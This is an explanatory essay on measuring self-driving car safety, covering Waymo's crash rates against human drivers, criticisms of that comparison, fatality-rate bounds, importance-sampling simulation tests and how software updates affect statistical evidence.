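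To estimate human crash rates, Waymo's researchers divide the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the distance such vehicles drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so they weight each area by the miles Waymo drives there. They count vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two of the vehicles whose miles are in the total. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

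People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the injury crash rate for human drivers. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. They don't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbags, which probably favours the human drivers.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, but others can check its crash reports and mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human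 drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The 68% reduction has a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 76%, if the human rate is exact. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. But the results varied widely by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the cars drove few miles. The results also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, since they classified only 22% of 736 crashes across all companies as serious enough to report.

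Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The age of the other cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study doesn't isolate sober drivers.

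Waymo's cars also drive empty between trips, when a crash can't injure anyone inside. But their airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

Some objections to the comparison remain unanswered. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Their cities get little snow, and the comparison can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The data also leave out freeways, where the cars entered closed lanes, so they don't show whether the cars are safe there. In The Verge, Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. A car that blocks an ambulance or an intersection, or passes a stopped school bus, can do harm without appearing in any crash count.

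These results are strong evidence that, in the conditions they cover, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would put the 95% upper limit at

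3 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 1.1 per 100 million miles,

which is about the national average. A single fatal crash would raise the limit to 1.7. The national average also includes freeways and rural roads, so a proper comparison would need the death rate for the streets that Waymo uses.

The serious-injury result is encouraging because the same kinds of crash often cause both serious injuries and deaths. If deaths fell in proportion, they would also be down by about 95%. But they may not, because a machine's rare errors can differ from people's. A car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have an unusual fault that causes fatal ones.

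Waymo's researchers have also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions show that the software could prevent many deaths that people cause, but not how many deaths it might cause through mistakes that people don't make.

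### Testing the dangerous moments more often

Most test miles are uneventful, so a simulator can save time by producing dangerous moments more often and then correcting for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let x stand for everything the surrounding traffic does during a drive, P(x) for the probability of that traffic on real roads, and q(x) for its probability in the test. With A as the event of a crash, the crash probability is

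P(A) ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(A|x_i) × P(x_i)/q(x_i)

where the sum runs over n test drives, with x_i drawn from q. The ratio P/q is the weight of each drive. A crash counts for little if the test made its circumstances much more common than they are in reality.

For example, suppose that another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and that the self-driving car crashes in 1% of those cases. The true crash probability is one in a million, so seeing 50 crashes would take about 50 million ordinary drives. If the test instead includes a cut-in on half of all drives, 10,000 drives contain about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of

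0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000, which is again one in a million. The test needed 5,000 times fewer drives.

Real traffic has too many variables for engineers to choose q by hand. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses reinforcement learning to choose it. The simulated traffic behaves normally most of the time, but at selected moments a network sets the probability that a nearby car will make a dangerous manoeuvre. Training rewards the network for reducing the random error in the estimated crash rate, not for causing as many crashes as possible. The team also removed the uneventful steps from the training data and joined the critical ones together. In one comparison this removed 99.3% of all steps, and a network trained with those steps left in learned nothing useful.

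The team first tested a simulated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6 million tests in normal simulated traffic and about once in 300 in the dangerous traffic. After weighting, the estimated rates for each type of crash matched those from normal traffic. The team needed the number of tests shown below to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Normal traffic | Dangerous traffic with weighting | Speed-up |
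|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre stretches, this cut the distance from 76 million kilometres to about 36,000. In the track tests, a real Lincoln sedan with open-source driving software reacted to virtual cars that a computer added to its surroundings, so hitting one did no damage.

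### Where the weights come from

The formula gives the right answer on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever a real crash could happen. If the test never includes a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, no weighting can account for those crashes. The simulator must also use the correct P(x), and the simulated car must crash in exactly the situations where the real one would.

The estimate will be wrong if either the frequency of dangerous cut-ins or the crash rate during them is wrong. If dangerous cut-ins happen on three drives in 10,000 instead of one, the true crash probability in the example is three in a million, but the estimate will still be one in a million. If the real car also crashes in 2% of cut-ins instead of 1%, the estimate is six times too low. Running more tests reduces random error but doesn't correct these errors. Gigaflow's 17.5 years between incidents also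 isn't a real-world crash rate, because its simulated traffic was unusually careful.

Feng and colleagues simulated normal traffic using recordings of human driving, and they call their method unbiased because its results match those from the simulated traffic. They did not compare the results with crashes on public roads. Their tests varied the road layout and how other vehicles moved, but they left weather and other conditions for later work.

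The method still reduces how much driving self-driving cars need to do. Ordinary cars and roadside cameras can record how often people cut in, so developers can measure P(x) without putting a self-driving car on the road. But they would need a great many recordings to estimate how often the rarest manoeuvres happen, and people may behave differently around a car with no driver.

Developers can also check a simulator against outcomes that are common enough to measure. A simulator used to predict deaths for Waymo's fleet should first predict about 15 intersection crashes and 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries over the 271.3 million miles. Matching those counts would be good evidence that it models ordinary conflicts well, but weaker evidence that it models fatal crashes well, because those may involve speeds and mistakes that rarely occur in less severe crashes.

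### When the software changes

Road miles are evidence about the version of the software that drove them, and companies keep changing their software. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* questions how much 30 billion miles would still show after a change to a single line of code. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strictest view, that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence.

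Waymo combines the miles from all its versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* finds three Waymo software versions in federal crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. Waymo argues that researchers have long grouped different products when studying a safety technology, and that splitting the data would make the results less certain. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but a new release could be worse than the average. Waymo relies on separate tests to approve each release.

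Waymo now drives enough to measure some outcomes for a single version. Its total mileage in four cities rose from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 to 262.7 million six months later, or about 3.5 million miles a week. At that pace, one version would take about nine weeks to cover the 33 million miles needed to detect a 20% change in injury crashes, and a year and a half to cover the 275 million needed to show anything about deaths.

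Older evidence can shorten this if there is good reason to trust it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with an assessor who already has some confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than a very low target ε. This confidence could come from simulation or from checks on the car's safety systems. The team then assumes the worst case that fits this belief. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below the human rate p is at least

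θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(p − ε)n))

If an assessor starts 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles of driving can raise that confidence to 95%. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, so the prior evidence barely reduces the driving required. In this calculation, simulation can therefore replace most of the road miles only if it has already made the assessor nearly certain that the car is that safe.

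A new software version can lose much of that advantage. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the new version could need 170 million miles where the old one needed 69 million, even though the assessor was 80% confident that the new one was safer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) found that earlier evidence similarly counts for less when the software stays the same but conditions change from winter to summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. The paper leaves software changes to future work.

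A company can also release a new version to a few cars first and add more as safe miles build up. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues, who call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable. They propose a statistical method for limiting the risk at each stage, because early claims of safety have a real chance of being wrong.

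Simulation could carry evidence across more directly by running both versions through the same scenarios:

new real rate ≈ old real rate × (new simulated rate ÷ old simulated rate)

Suppose the old version has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on the road but only 0.33 in simulation, and the new version has 0.30 in simulation. The new version's estimated rate on the road is 0.67 × 0.30 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.61 per million miles. The simulator misses about half the crashes, but this doesn't bias the estimate if it misses the same share for both versions.

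The simulator's error doesn't cancel out if the update changes how the car behaves in situations the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulated comparison of the old and new software would have revealed Waymo's school-bus fault only if a simulated bus had triggered it.
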